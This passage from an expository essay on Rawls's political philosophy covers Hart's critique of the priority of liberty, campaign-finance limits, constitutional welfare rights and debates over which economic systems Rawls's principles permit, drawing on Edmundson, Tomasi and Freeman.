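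Legislatures have to regulate liberties, since two marches can't use the same street at the same time. Under Rawls's rule, they may restrict a basic liberty only to protect liberty. For example, a legislature may delay publication of a suspect's confession to ensure a fair trial, but not to save the court the cost of moving the trial to another city.

Under this rule, even some reasons of justice cannot justify restricting a basic liberty. In *In Pursuit of Constitutional Welfare Rights* (1973), the constitutional lawyer Frank Michelman gives the example of someone who lectures on a scientific theory of racial inferiority. The lectures might make it harder for some citizens to find work, which would damage fair equality of opportunity. But fair opportunity belongs to the second principle, which Rawls ranks below the basic liberties, so a legislature apparently may not silence the lecturer.

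Rawls's rule determines which reasons count, but not how long the newspapers should have to wait. To decide that, he told delegates and legislators to look for the best total system of liberty, and he admitted they would have to rely partly on their sense of balance.

### Hart's objection

In *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticized the first principle, which then required "the most extensive" system of basic liberties. He argued that when liberties conflict, nobody can tell which system is the most extensive, so people can only ask which liberty is worth more.

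Even the rules of debate, Rawls's own example, do not show that one system contains more liberty than another. Suppose sixty people have a hall for an hour. Without rules, each may speak whenever he likes, while with rules each may speak for one minute. The second arrangement does not contain more liberty by any measure. We prefer it because being heard for a minute is more valuable than being allowed to shout for an hour, and Hart thought that the preference rested entirely on this judgment of value.

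In that case the judgment is easy, because everyone would make it. It is harder when free speech conflicts with privacy. Pomona College class notes on Hart's article illustrate this with the question of whether it would be worse to want to keep a secret in a country where the press may print anything, or to want information that the press may not print. Hart did not think the parties in the original position could answer. According to the notes, there may be no answer, because some people care more about privacy and others about a free press.

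Privacy is another problem because it is not on Rawls's list of basic liberties. If only a basic liberty can justify limiting a basic liberty, no legislature could stop a newspaper from publishing a stranger's medical records. Hart doubted that Rawls meant to rule out such a law.

Hart also pointed out that when everyone has a liberty, each person can use it but is also exposed to everyone else's use of it. In a village of a thousand people, a right to publish rumours lets you write about your 999 neighbours and lets each of them write about you. Whether you should want this right depends on how much you enjoy gossip and how much you fear being the subject of it.

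As another test, Rawls had suggested asking which system of liberties a representative equal citizen would rationally prefer. Hart replied that Rawls had said too little about this citizen's interests for anyone to work out what she would prefer.

If Hart is right, legislators can reasonably give different weights to speech and privacy, just as they can to income and self-respect. But the consequences are more serious for speech and privacy, because the weights affect whether a law violates a basic liberty, and Rawls relied on the basic liberties to limit what a majority may enact.

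Hart also doubted the priority of liberty. Suppose a poor country could double wages by suspending elections for ten years. If the parties give liberty priority, the worst outcome is to be a poor man who cares nothing for voting and would rather have the money. If they do not, the worst outcome is to care deeply about voting and lose it because others wanted higher wages. Hart concluded that the parties could not tell which was worse, so caution alone gave them no reason to choose Rawls's ranking.

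### Rawls's reply

In the 1981 lecture, Rawls conceded that his book had not adequately explained why the liberties come first and had given no satisfactory criterion for adjusting them to one another. He answered both points with a fuller account of what citizens need liberties for.

He attributed two "moral powers" to citizens. Each is connected with what he called a fundamental case, in which citizens use that power on a subject that affects everything else:

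| Moral power | Fundamental case | Liberties that protect it |
|---|---|---|
| A sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them | Judging the basic structure and social policies | The political liberties and freedom of thought |
| The ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life | Deciding how to live over a whole life | Liberty of conscience and freedom of association |

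The other basic liberties, such as freedom of the person and the protections of the rule of law, are there to secure these.

The parties rank the liberties first because they represent people with these two powers, not because every self-interested person would choose liberty over money. Rawls therefore no longer needed Hart's comparison of worst outcomes to favor liberty. But his argument now depends openly on a liberal conception of the citizen.

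Rawls gave up the idea that the liberties should be adjusted to give people as much liberty as possible. A constitution should instead provide a "fully adequate scheme" that lets all citizens develop their two moral powers and use them fully in the two fundamental cases. He thought it made no sense to maximise these powers, because nobody can maximise two things at once, and it would be absurd even to try to maximise the number of times a person affirms her plan of life.

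Each liberty has a "central range of application", which the constitution must protect. Outside it, delegates and legislators should ask how significant a particular freedom is, meaning how much citizens need it in one of the fundamental cases. For political speech, Rawls took three fixed points from American constitutional history:

- The government may not punish people for defaming it, an offence called seditious libel.
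- It may not censor the press before publication, except in special cases.
- It may not punish people for advocating revolution, unless they are inciting immediate lawless violence.

Rawls would have allowed a government to suppress political speech only in a crisis so severe that democratic institutions could no longer work. He thought the United States had never been in one. The country held elections even during the Civil War, in 1862 and 1864.

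Advertising shows that the constitution protects speech less when the speech is less significant. A legislature may forbid job advertisements that exclude women, although this restricts their content, because freedom to advertise jobs is not a basic liberty and the ban protects fair opportunity. It may punish a firm for false claims about its products, but not a preacher for false claims about religion. Rawls thought much of the advertising by large firms with nearly identical products was wasteful, and suggested that the law might enforce agreements between them to spend less on it. But the law could not enforce a citizen's agreement to sell her vote, because basic liberties are inalienable.

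### How much the reply settles

Rawls now had an answer to part of Hart's point about privacy. A newspaper that prints a shopkeeper's medical records does not help citizens judge their institutions. The law may therefore forbid it, as Rawls said it may forbid the defamation of private persons, even though privacy is not on his list of basic liberties.

Voters may need to know that a president is losing her memory, but they probably do not need to know that she once had a miscarriage. One law might let newspapers print anything about her health, another only what affects her work, and a third only what an independent doctor has confirmed affects her work. The moral powers do not seem to require any particular one of these laws, but they do rule out a law that lets the president jail reporters who ask about her health.

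*What Are Basic Liberties?* distinguishes two phases in Rawls's method. In the first, he draws up an abstract list of the liberties necessary for the full use of the moral powers. In the second, he judges the significance of more particular liberties and resolves conflicts between them. If particular liberties also had to be strictly necessary, the list would be very short, since people could surely develop a sense of justice in a country without political cartoons. Rawls avoids this problem by treating particular liberties as more or less significant, but someone must then judge how significant each one is, as Hart had said all along.

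The fixed points are also less universal than they appear. Germany's constitution lets its constitutional court ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order, even when there is no crisis. Rawls could reply that what counts as adequate depends on a society's circumstances, and Germany in 1949 had good reason to be cautious. This seems fair, but it means a just constitution could reject something he called a fixed point.

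Rawls protected the centre of each liberty and left its outer limits unsettled. He may not have minded this, since he said that a philosophical view does enough if it brings conscientious people close enough to agreement to cooperate fairly. He also kept the list of basic liberties short because every addition would create new conflicts and bring back the unguided balancing he hoped to avoid. Since more than one scheme of liberties can be adequate, the first principle also leaves legislatures a range of just laws.

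A constitution can protect the central range of every liberty only if those ranges never conflict. Rawls believed this was possible under reasonably favourable conditions. He could not derive that belief from the moral powers, so he appealed to the experience of democracies. Money in elections is a hard test of it, because the issue seems to affect both free speech and political equality near their centres.

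### Limits on campaign spending

In 1974, the US Congress capped candidates' total campaign spending and their spending from their own fortunes. It also limited each independent supporter to spending $1,000 a year on a candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates but struck down the spending caps, which it said directly and substantially restricted political speech. The Court accepted that Congress could act to prevent corruption, but it called the idea of limiting some people's speech to increase the relative influence of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

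The Court's view has some merit, because printing, halls and airtime cost money. A citizen who may spend only $1,000 cannot buy a full page in a large newspaper to explain what is wrong with a candidate. If the cap applied to spending on religious pamphlets, Rawls would surely have called it a restriction.

But Rawls found the decision "profoundly dismaying", because the first principle guarantees the fair value of the political liberties to rich and poor alike. He compared the political process to a public facility with limited space. An hour of television before an election has room for 120 half-minute advertisements, so if one donor buys 110, everyone else has to share the other ten.

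Rawls gave this guarantee only to the political liberties. If the state tried to make every liberty equally useful to everyone by giving everybody the same income, it would have to give up inequalities that benefit everyone. If it paid for each citizen's religious projects according to their cost, people who felt obliged to build cathedrals would get more than people who prayed at home, and this would cause religious conflict.

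Rawls therefore treated spending limits as rules of order for elections, like taking turns at a meeting. He set three conditions for them:

1. They do not restrict the content of speech or favour any political doctrine.
2. They do not put an undue burden on any group, and they affect all groups equitably.
3. They are a rational way to achieve fair value, and no equally effective and considerably less restrictive alternative is known and available.

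He thinks a ban on large donations passes the second condition. A rule closing public squares to speakers might fail it, because poor groups often cannot afford any other way to reach people.

Rawls also used the Court's own cases to criticize it. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Court had said that every citizen should have an "equally effective voice" in electing a state legislature. It would be odd for the Constitution to forbid a state to give some citizens ten votes while forbidding Congress to stop the rich from buying the same influence. He compared *Buckley* to the Court's early twentieth-century decisions that treated bargains between employers and workers as free, however unequal their power.

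His conditions don't settle which burdens are undue. A law limiting each newspaper to one page of election news a day would be terrible, but it would favour no doctrine, so the second condition must exclude it, not the first. But Rawls said that we judge whether a burden is undue in light of the purpose of achieving fair value, and the more a legislature cares about equal influence, the more burdens will seem acceptable to it. He could answer, surely rightly, that the page limit invades the central range of press freedom, but Buckley's defenders say the same about the cap on spending.

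The notes from Pomona College raise the related worry that rich newspaper owners will influence politics more than other people do, and that a government could prevent this only by limiting the press more than most of us would want. A cap on advertising might even increase the owners' advantage, because their competitors could no longer buy advertisements to respond.

Rawls thought the caps might well have been ineffective but were "admissible attempts" given what anyone knew in 1974. On his view, the Court should check that the election law the legislature has designed is compatible with the constitution, but should not design that law itself.

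Even Rawls, therefore, does not treat a spending cap quite like ordinary policy. A legislature may choose a sales tax because it expects faster growth, but it may cap political spending only for a reason that comes from the liberties themselves. The rising cost of campaigns, which was one of the reasons offered for the 1974 law, does not qualify. If money distorts elections badly enough, the legislature must act, whether through caps, public funding or free airtime.

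This makes the dispute different from the one over the school taxes, where both sides could accept that the sales tax and the income tax were just. On campaign spending, one side thinks that any cap violates the first principle, and the other thinks that doing nothing may violate it. Courts in similar democracies have split in the same way. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court found that limits on spending by outside groups infringed freedom of expression, but upheld them for the sake of fair elections. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on independent spending by corporations.

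Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much influence a million dollars of advertising buys and whether public funding would offset it. Rawls said that societies might lack the necessary experience and theory and would have to proceed by trial and error. He had said much the same about the difference principle. He put the first principle in the constitution because he thought people could easily see when a law violated it, but this does not seem to be true for the fair value of political liberty.

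### Constitutional essentials

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how citizens with different religions and philosophies could accept the same government. Under his principle of legitimacy, quoted in Perju's *The Second Coming of Political Liberalism* (2024), a government uses its power properly only if it acts under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably endorse, though they do not have to endorse every law.

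Rawls counted two things as constitutional essentials. The first is the general structure of government, including the powers of the legislature, executive and courts and the scope of majority rule. Several structures may be just, such as presidential and parliamentary systems. The second is the basic rights and liberties that majorities must respect, which he thought could vary much less.

Rawls also counted freedom of movement, free choice of occupation and a social minimum that covers every citizen's basic needs among the constitutional essentials. People who are starving or who have never been to school cannot take part in politics or make much use of freedom of conscience. He suggested that a principle requiring society to meet basic needs might come before the first principle. He left fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle out of the essentials, though he thought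 justice required them.

The comparison of four economies shows how much this leaves to the legislature. The least advantaged received 10,000 in Economy A, 12,000 in B, 30,000 in C and 20,000 in D. If basic needs cost 11,000, the social minimum excludes only A, where everyone has the same income but it is too low to meet those needs. B, C and D all respect the constitutional essentials, but the difference principle also excludes B and D, which leaves only C in the range of just arrangements. A legislature that chooses D therefore acts constitutionally but unjustly. Its laws may still be legitimate, so citizens should usually comply with them and vote for a government that will move towards C.

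Rawls had several reasons for having the constitution settle the basic liberties but not the distribution of income. He thought the basic liberties were more urgent to settle and easier to agree on, and that it was easier to see whether a society has them. He also wrote in 1981 that the history of successful constitutions suggested that principles for regulating economic inequality do not work well as constitutional limits.

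This line holds even though people can disagree about what basic needs cost, and so about whether a society meets the social minimum. If the true figure is 14,000, B violates the constitution too. But to check the minimum, a judge only has to find out whether people have enough food, shelter, schooling and so on, which he could do with a survey. To apply the difference principle, he would have to take sides in economists' disputes about taxes and growth.

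### Michelman on welfare rights

Twenty years earlier, Michelman had searched *A Theory of Justice* for welfare rights that a court could enforce. He asked separately whether the principles support such rights, whether a constitution should include them, and whether judges should enforce them when a legislature fails to. Someone can answer yes to the first question and no to the others, because a right can influence politics without a lawsuit.

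Michelman drew on Rawls's focus on the basic structure to answer the objection that welfare rights take from careful, hard-working people and give to those who wasted their chances. Suppose an economy has a hundred workers and ninety secure jobs. Ten workers will be insecure however careful everyone is, and imprudence helps explain only which ten. Welfare rights might then correct a fault in the structure of the economy rather than reward imprudence.

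Michelman distinguished two forms that the rights could take. One, which he called an insurance right, entitles a person to have a particular need met when it arises, such as shelter or medical care. The other is a right to a minimum income, say half the median. He thought judges were more likely to find insurance rights in general phrases like "equal protection of the laws". But the difference principle seems to support a right to a minimum income at least as well, because it requires a social minimum, which cash payments can provide. Rawls's theory therefore gives no special support to the kind of right that courts would find easiest to recognise.

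Michelman did not expect Rawls's principles to settle such questions by themselves. He called the precepts of the second principle "indeterminate and debatable" when people apply them to particular circumstances. He also noted that Rawls was mainly concerned with ideal theory. Courts might need to enforce welfare rights in an unjust society even if they would not need to in a nearly just one.

In *Rethinking Constitutional Welfare Rights*, Goodwin Liu explains that Michelman had earlier described these claims as complaints that people had too little of certain goods, not that others had more. Liu calls Michelman's 1973 article one of the first serious attempts to connect constitutional theory with Rawls. The article discusses the source of the right to a minimum and courts' authority to act on it.

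In *The Impossibility of Finding Welfare Rights in the Constitution*, Bork (1979) objected that Michelman was creating rights from moral philosophy instead of the Constitution's text, history and structure, and warned that this would replace government by elected representatives with government by judges. The objection has some force against a judge who uses *A Theory of Justice* to find a right to housing in the Fourteenth Amendment, but less when the constitution states the right. Michelman cited a proposed article for Washington State's constitution that would have required the state to provide care for the needy, decent housing and freedom from "the anxieties of old age". A judge applying it would at least have had a text to rely on, though freedom from anxiety seems hard to enforce.

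In *Constitutional Essentials* (2022), Michelman returned to Rawls and asked how thick or thin constitutional guarantees should be. A thin guarantee is easier to accept. According to Winter's *Just Self-Government* (2023), the central claim of liberal constitutionalism is that a "diplomatically abstract" set of principles can deflect disagreement. Americans on both sides of *Buckley*, for example, can endorse freedom of speech. But if the constitution guarantees only that, someone still has to decide whether it allows a cap on campaign spending. A thicker guarantee would settle the matter, but the losing side might then reasonably refuse to endorse the constitution.

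### Whether courts should enforce the limits

Many countries let judges strike down laws that violate the constitution, a practice called judicial review. Rawls said in 1981 that his view left room for it, and in *Political Liberalism* he did not claim that every just democracy needs it. He called the Supreme Court an exemplar of public reason, since judges must justify their decisions by political values that all citizens can share. Perju doubts that this describes the present Court, and notes that Rawls thought the Court had often failed badly. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who opposes judicial review, called Rawls's picture of courts naive.

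Judicial review, like a criminal trial, is an imperfect procedure. Suppose that 10 of 100 laws before a court violate the constitution, and that the judges assess nine laws in ten correctly. They will strike down 9 of the 10 unconstitutional laws and 9 of the 90 constitutional ones, so half of the laws they strike down will have been within the legislature's authority. If they strike down a law only when the violation is very clear, they might strike down 6 unconstitutional laws and 1 constitutional one.

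Which court is better depends on the laws. If the bad laws tax a church or take away a minority's vote, the cautious court upholds three more of them than the stricter court, and the people harmed may never win an election to repeal them. If the cases concern the details of libel law, the stricter court overrules eight more decisions that voters were entitled to make. Voters may have to live with those rulings for decades, since only a constitutional amendment or a later court can reverse them. These different risks are a good reason for judges to be strict about the central range of each liberty and to leave most other questions to legislatures.

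Advising judges to defer to legislatures outside the central range of free speech would not have saved the 1974 spending caps, because the judges in *Buckley* thought that they were protecting that central range. Judges, like legislators, can disagree about where the central range ends, and a court of nine also settles such disagreements by majority vote.

Courts can enforce a social minimum more cautiously. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and requires the state to take reasonable steps, within its resources, to provide it. In *Grootboom* (2000), people who had been evicted and were living on a sports field sued the government. The Constitutional Court declined to define a minimum amount of housing because it lacked the information. But it ruled that the government's housing programme was unreasonable because it did nothing for people in desperate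 need. The legislature and the government still had to decide what kind of help to provide and how much to spend.

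## Disputes over which economic systems are permitted

The widest choice Rawls left open was between economic systems. According to Wilson's review of *Republic of Equals*, Rawls claimed in *A Theory of Justice* that his principles do not settle whether private owners, the state or workers' cooperatives should own the means of production, such as factories, land and banks. Rawls thought each country should decide in light of its own history and traditions.

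Other philosophers start from much the same framework but reach different conclusions about which economic systems it permits. William Edmundson thinks it permits only a form of socialism, while John Tomasi thinks it permits only forms of capitalism.

### Rawls's five systems

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, compared five economic systems and asked which of them could satisfy both principles:

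| System | Who controls productive property | Rawls's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire capitalism | Private owners, with few limits | Unjust, because it offers only formal equality and a low social minimum |
| Welfare-state capitalism | Private owners, often a small class | Unjust, because it does not secure the fair value of the political liberties or fair opportunity, and has no principle of reciprocity |
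| Command socialism | A one-party state, through a central plan | Unjust, because it violates the basic liberties |
| Property-owning democracy | Private owners, with holdings widely spread | Can be just |
| Liberal socialism | The public, through firms that compete in markets | Can be just |

Many readers took *A Theory of Justice* as a defence of the welfare state. Rawls accepted some of the blame, and said the book had a serious fault in not stressing the contrast between the welfare state and property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade.

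Suppose twenty families own nearly all the large firms in one country. The government taxes their profits every year and pays generous benefits to anyone in need. In another country, the government taxes large inheritances, pays for excellent schools and gives every young adult a block of shares. A cleaner might have an income of 20,000 in either country. But in the first, the families can threaten to close their factories if parliament passes a law they dislike, and can pay for the campaigns of politicians who agree with them.

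According to Rawls, a welfare state redistributes income at the end of each period, once it is clear who needs help, while a property-owning democracy spreads capital and skills at the beginning, so that fewer people need help later. He feared that a welfare state would produce a discouraged underclass that depended on benefits and took no part in politics.

Under liberal socialism, several parties compete for office, people choose their own jobs, and workers may elect the managers of their firms, which buy and sell in ordinary markets. If a public bank charges 5 per cent interest, a factory expecting a return of 8 per cent will borrow and one expecting 2 per cent will not. The money goes to the better use, as it would under capitalism, but no private lender receives the interest as income.

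Rawls compared the systems as they are supposed to work, setting aside whether officials would be corrupt or incompetent and whether citizens would obey the rules. He also assumed that a system will not achieve a political value it does not aim at. This assumption excludes the welfare state, which does not aim at fair value, but it makes the exclusion partly a matter of definition. If the country with the twenty families banned political donations, paid for all campaigns from taxes and gave every child an excellent education, Rawls could say it was no longer a welfare state in his sense. Whether it would then be just depends on whether such measures can work while a few people own most of the economy.

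### Edmundson's case for liberal socialism

Rawls considered two wider property rights but left both off his list of basic liberties: a right to own means of production privately, and an equal right to take part in controlling means of production that society owns. He thought citizens could develop their two moral powers without either right.

Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, argued that a just constitution must include the right to take part in control. He developed the argument in a 2017 book, *John Rawls: Reticent Socialist*. Its main premises come from Rawls:

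1. The first principle guarantees the fair value of the political liberties, so the constitution must secure it.
2. Unequal wealth tends to become unequal political influence, and people use that influence to gain more wealth and to protect what they have.
3. The delegates to the constitutional convention know this, and should not take avoidable risks with a basic liberty.
4. Private ownership of the main means of production is such a risk, and public ownership avoids it.

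Edmundson calls the second premise the "fact of domination". For example, the owners of a mining company might pay for a party's election campaign. If the party wins and cuts the tax on mines, the owners have more money for the next campaign. Rawls considered it common sense that this tends to happen, and complained that constitutional governments had never seriously tried to prevent it.

Rawls's remedies for private-property economies included public funding of parties and limits on political spending. Edmundson objects that the wealthy can influence both the legislatures that have to enact these measures and the courts that have to uphold them. He points to the US Supreme Court's decisions from *Buckley* to *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the last of which struck down limits on the total that one donor could give to candidates and parties. Wealth may also affect which proposals people discuss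 before the legislature meets.

The third premise is based on Rawls's reply to utilitarians that the parties would rather guarantee their liberties directly than rely on a calculation of welfare. Edmundson thinks the delegates should be equally cautious about ownership. In a magazine article, *The philosophical case for socialism*, he asks what would "possess us to risk being dominated economically, and then politically".

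He also answers Rawls's view that economic questions are too hard to settle in a constitution. It is hard to tell whether a mine owner has too much influence over parliament, but easy to tell whether the public owns the mine. If he is right, public ownership is the kind of thing Rawls thought a constitution should guarantee.

The proposal covers only what Lenin called the "commanding heights" of the economy, such as transport and finance, so a baker could still own her bakery. Incomes would still differ, since the right to control a firm is separate from the right to its revenue, and the difference principle could regulate what people earn. Edmundson mentions one possible design, by the economist John Roemer, in which firms compete for profit and all citizens receive the profits as a dividend.

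Unlike Rawls, Edmundson denies that a country may reasonably choose private ownership because it suits its traditions. He thinks even a property-owning democracy that merely permits private ownership of the commanding heights of the economy is too dangerous.

### Whether public ownership is safer

Public ownership also gives some people power over others. A minister who controls the state bank could refuse a loan to a newspaper that criticises her. Edmundson's account of domination includes people who gain political influence without being rich and use it to entrench themselves. Rawls would have made this harder by dividing economic power among many firms, but somebody has to keep ministers out of the firms' decisions. A legislature could weaken the rules that do this, just as it could weaken a limit on donations. Judges who strike down spending caps might also decide that very few industries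 count as commanding heights.

So it is not obvious which system a cautious delegate would choose. Public ownership removes one source of domination but may add another. There is also little experience of free, multi-party countries where the public owns nearly all large firms, so a delegate might reasonably think public ownership riskier.

Alan Thomas, who wrote *Republic of Equals*, agrees with Edmundson that the constitution must secure the fair value of political liberty, but thinks it should do so through a property-owning democracy. Edmundson replies that to keep private holdings equal, a government would have to restrict how people sell, lend and give away their shares. He cites Kevin Vallier's argument that this might require a vast bureaucracy, which could reduce the fair value of political liberty.

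This is a good objection to a system that keeps everyone's holdings equal, but Rawls wanted to prevent large concentrations of wealth, which is much easier. A heavy tax on bequests above a million would break up the biggest fortunes over a generation or two, and nobody would need permission to sell a share. The tax might not be enough, since a person can make a billion within one lifetime and spend some of it on elections.

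According to Edmundson, Martin O'Neill takes the more permissive view that several kinds of economy could plausibly achieve both fair value and fair opportunity. Edmundson replies that this overlooks the risk, because the delegates have to choose a constitution they can rely on, not one that might work.

Rawls imagined Karl Marx objecting that no system with private ownership of the means of production could satisfy the two principles, and he called this a major difficulty. But he thought one must also ask whether liberal socialism would do significantly better, and said that if it would, his own theory would support socialism. Asking that question seems the right reply to Edmundson, who makes a strong case that private wealth endangers fair value but a weaker one that public ownership would protect it.

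### Tomasi's wider economic liberties

In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), Tomasi argued that the right to own productive property is a basic liberty. He kept Rawls's test of what citizens need to develop and exercise their moral powers, but thought Rawls had applied it inconsistently.

Rawls's list of basic liberties includes the right to own personal property and to choose an occupation. Tomasi, in *Reply to Samuel Freeman*, says the reasons for these rights also support a right to own a business and to decide the terms on which one works. He compares Rawls's narrow right of occupation to a rule that lets people choose their religion but not how many days a week they attend services. That rule would not amount to religious freedom, so Rawls needs to explain why the narrow right is enough for work.

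Tomasi's example is Amy, whose plan of life centres on her dog-washing business, Pup-in-the-Tub. Many people don't want to own a business, but the political liberties are basic even though many people don't want to campaign for a presidential candidate. In his view, everyone needs to be able to choose. Under private ownership, Amy can start a firm, Gary can work on an assembly line and Carl can join a cooperative. If the state requires social ownership, it makes part of that choice for them.

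He concludes that both of Rawls's preferred systems are unjust. He would accept a form of laissez-faire capitalism, or a limited welfare state with a tax-funded safety net and support for schools. Under either, he thinks institutions should maximise the wealth that the lowest-paid workers personally control.

The philosopher Samuel Freeman, a defender of Rawls, disputed this in *Can Economic Liberties Be Basic Liberties?*. He argued that a basic liberty must be necessary for all citizens, not just important to many people's plans. Many workers in northern Europe build their lives around unemployment insurance, the right to strike and a say in how their firms are run, but those rights are not basic liberties either. Those countries also limit economic freedom, yet most people in them direct their own lives perfectly well.

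The comparison with campaigning helps Tomasi, since a right can matter to people who never use it. But the political liberties protect people who don't campaign, because other citizens' campaigns can remove a government that abuses its power. It is less clear how Amy's ownership of a dog wash protects Gary. Tomasi also says that private property helps secure civil and political rights, which is plausible for newspapers. But that argument supports having many independent owners, and a property-owning democracy would have more of them than laissez-faire capitalism.

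Amy is also an odd example against Edmundson's kind of socialism, because her dog wash is not on the commanding heights of the economy and she could keep it. To exclude Edmundson's system, Tomasi has to show that citizens need the right to own a railway or a bank, a right that very few people will ever be able to use.

Freedom over the terms of work raises another difficulty, similar to Hart's about gossip in a village. If everyone may agree to any working hours, a cleaner who wants an eight-hour day may have to accept fourteen hours because other people will. Freeman notes that a legal limit mainly restricts employers, since a worker who wants more hours can take a second job or work overtime at a higher rate. Whether the wider freedom is worth having depends on whether a person values being able to offer long hours more than she fears having to accept them.

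### How much an economic liberty protects

Freeman also objects that a government may limit a basic liberty only to protect liberty. If Amy has a basic right to her income and her contracts, the government apparently cannot tax her to pay for schools, stop her from fixing prices with the other dog washers in town, or buy her land for a railway without her consent. Even classical defenders of the free market allowed governments to do most of these things.

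Tomasi replies that the liberties have a limited scope. He holds that people have a right to keep "some very significant portion" of their income and to leave large bequests, but no right to avoid all taxes or to fix prices.

This answers the objection but makes it harder to argue against property-owning democracy. Suppose the government takes 40 per cent of Amy's income and half of whatever she bequeaths above a million. She keeps 60,000 of an income of 100,000 and can leave 1.5 million of an estate of 2 million. Those look like significant portions, and the tax on bequests could help to pay for other people's shares. Alan Patten poses a dilemma in *Are The Economic Liberties Basic?*. Ordinary liberals can accept modest economic liberties, but liberties strong enough to exclude the ordinary liberal view seem to exclude even minimal taxation. Tomasi needs liberties of intermediate strength,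 and he has not shown how strong the moral powers require them to be.

*The Fair Value of Economic Liberty* argues, against Tomasi, that if economic liberties are basic, as he claims, a just society must make sure that people with similar talents and dispositions are about equally able to use them. Amy's right to open a business is worth little if she cannot raise the money for a bath and a hair dryer. The argument is appealing, but Tomasi can reply that Rawls guaranteed the fair value only of the political liberties. The paper would need a further reason to treat owning a business more like voting than like religion, where the state does not pay for places of worship.

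Tomasi and Freeman also disagree about which economic system would make people richer. Freeman thinks that markets work well only when lawmakers design property and contract rules for efficiency, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if rules designed to protect self-direction had the same effect. Tomasi thinks that people who are free to act on what they know about their own trades and neighbourhoods will be inventive and productive. He aligns his view with Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek, and Rawls's with Keynes and Meade.

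But growth would not settle what counts as a benefit. Suppose a cleaner would earn 22,000 under one system, with no say in her firm, and 20,000 under another, where she could vote for its managers. The first system is better by Tomasi's measure. Rawls's index could favour either, because it also includes the powers that go with offices and the social bases of self-respect.

### A guaranteed minimum instead of the difference principle

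Rawls used the term "mixed conceptions" for views that keep his basic liberties but replace the difference principle. He thought the strongest was the principle of restricted utility, which guarantees the basic liberties, fair opportunity and a minimum income, and then requires maximizing average well-being.

Rawls conceded that views such as restricted utility were "much more difficult to argue against" than utilitarianism, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His main argument against utilitarianism was that a person could lose her freedom, or everything she had, for the sake of other people's gains. Restricted utility guarantees her freedom and an adequate income, so she has much less to fear.

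Restricted utility and the difference principle still give different results for two of the four economies compared earlier. The three groups had incomes of 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000 in Economy C, and 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 in Economy D. Suppose the groups are equal in size, both economies protect the liberties and fair opportunity, and the minimum is 15,000. The average income is 90,000 in C and about 207,000 in D. D also has the higher average well-being if every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Restricted utility therefore favours D, while the difference principle requires C.

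One of Rawls's reasons for preferring the difference principle is reciprocity. If people start from equal shares, those who gain more should not do so at the expense of those who gain less. A move from C to D violates this condition because it costs each member of the poorest group 10,000 a year for life. Rawls thought that people return benefits much more reliably than they accept losses out of sympathy for the better off. He added that citizens would keep arguing about which economy had the highest average well-being.

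Rawls also asked how anyone would set the minimum. In *A Theory of Justice*, he suspected that people who set it by intuition might be following the difference principle without realising it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron answered that the minimum could instead cover the basic needs of a decent life, and Rawls admitted that his earlier claim was mistaken.

Rawls accepted that a minimum based on needs would keep the poor from becoming desperate enough to turn to violence. But he thought they might still feel left out, become cynical and withdraw from public life. A supporter of restricted utility could reply that if this happened, the government should raise the minimum until it stopped. In the example, any minimum above 20,000 and up to 30,000 rules out D and leaves C as the best choice, so the two principles would agree.

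Rawls thought the minimums might turn out to be close, and that the case for the difference principle over restricted utility was "less clear and decisive" than the case against utilitarianism. His argument from reciprocity still seems fairly strong to anyone who thinks equal shares are the right starting point, but others may see little wrong with D.

Rawls associated restricted utility with the welfare state, but as he defined it, restricted utility includes the fair value of the political liberties and fair opportunity, neither of which his welfare state secures. So besides giving up the difference principle, a defender of the welfare state must either show that a country can protect politics from concentrated wealth, as O'Neill's view suggests, or weaken the guarantee of fair value. Edmundson recognises that Rawlsians could weaken this guarantee to avoid socialism, but he thinks they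 would lose one of their best defences of the difference principle, which is that the other principles already prevent extreme inequality.

### The ranges compared

The four views admit the following systems:

| System | Rawls | Edmundson | Tomasi | Restricted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire capitalism | No | No | Yes, with a safety net | No |
| Welfare-state capitalism | No | No | Yes, in a limited form | Only if it also secures fair value and fair opportunity |
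| Command socialism | No | No | No | No |
| Property-owning democracy | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it gives the highest average well-being |
| Liberal socialism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it gives the highest average well-being |

No economic system is acceptable on all four views, and command socialism is the only one that all four reject. Tomasi and Rawls accept none of the same systems, so the disagreement would remain even if Edmundson's view were excluded.

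The ranges may overlap more for particular laws. Parliaments usually vote on matters such as school budgets, price-fixing and the sale of a railway rather than on a whole economic system. All four views could support public money for schools and a ban on price-fixing. But laws that seem harmless individually can together create a system that some of these views condemn.

Better evidence would help settle some of the disagreements. Edmundson would have little reason to insist on public ownership if several property-owning democracies had kept political influence roughly equal for a century, and Rawls would have to reconsider permitting such systems if their richest citizens had gained control of every parliament. Even with such evidence, the two might disagree about how equal political influence must be and how much risk the delegates may take, which are questions about what the first principle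 means.

Tomasi's disagreement with Rawls is mostly of this second kind. He could learn that liberal socialism made the poor richer than any form of capitalism and still reject it, because he thinks it takes away a basic liberty. The dispute over restricted utility is of both kinds. Researchers could study whether people who live on a basic minimum withdraw from politics, but they can't use a survey to settle whether it is just for the better off to gain at the expense of the poor.

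Suppose a parliament votes to buy the country's banks and railways from their owners. Rawls could treat this as a choice within the permitted range, which the vote settles for now. A citizen who agrees with Tomasi would say that the majority has violated a basic liberty. If parliament had voted against the purchase, a citizen who agrees with Edmundson would say that it had no right to leave the banks in private hands. Rawls would probably still tell both citizens to comply and keep arguing, because he reserved civil disobedience for substantial and clear injustices, and each alleged injustice would be clear only to people who already shared that citizen's view of the first principle.

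## Disagreement about the principles themselves

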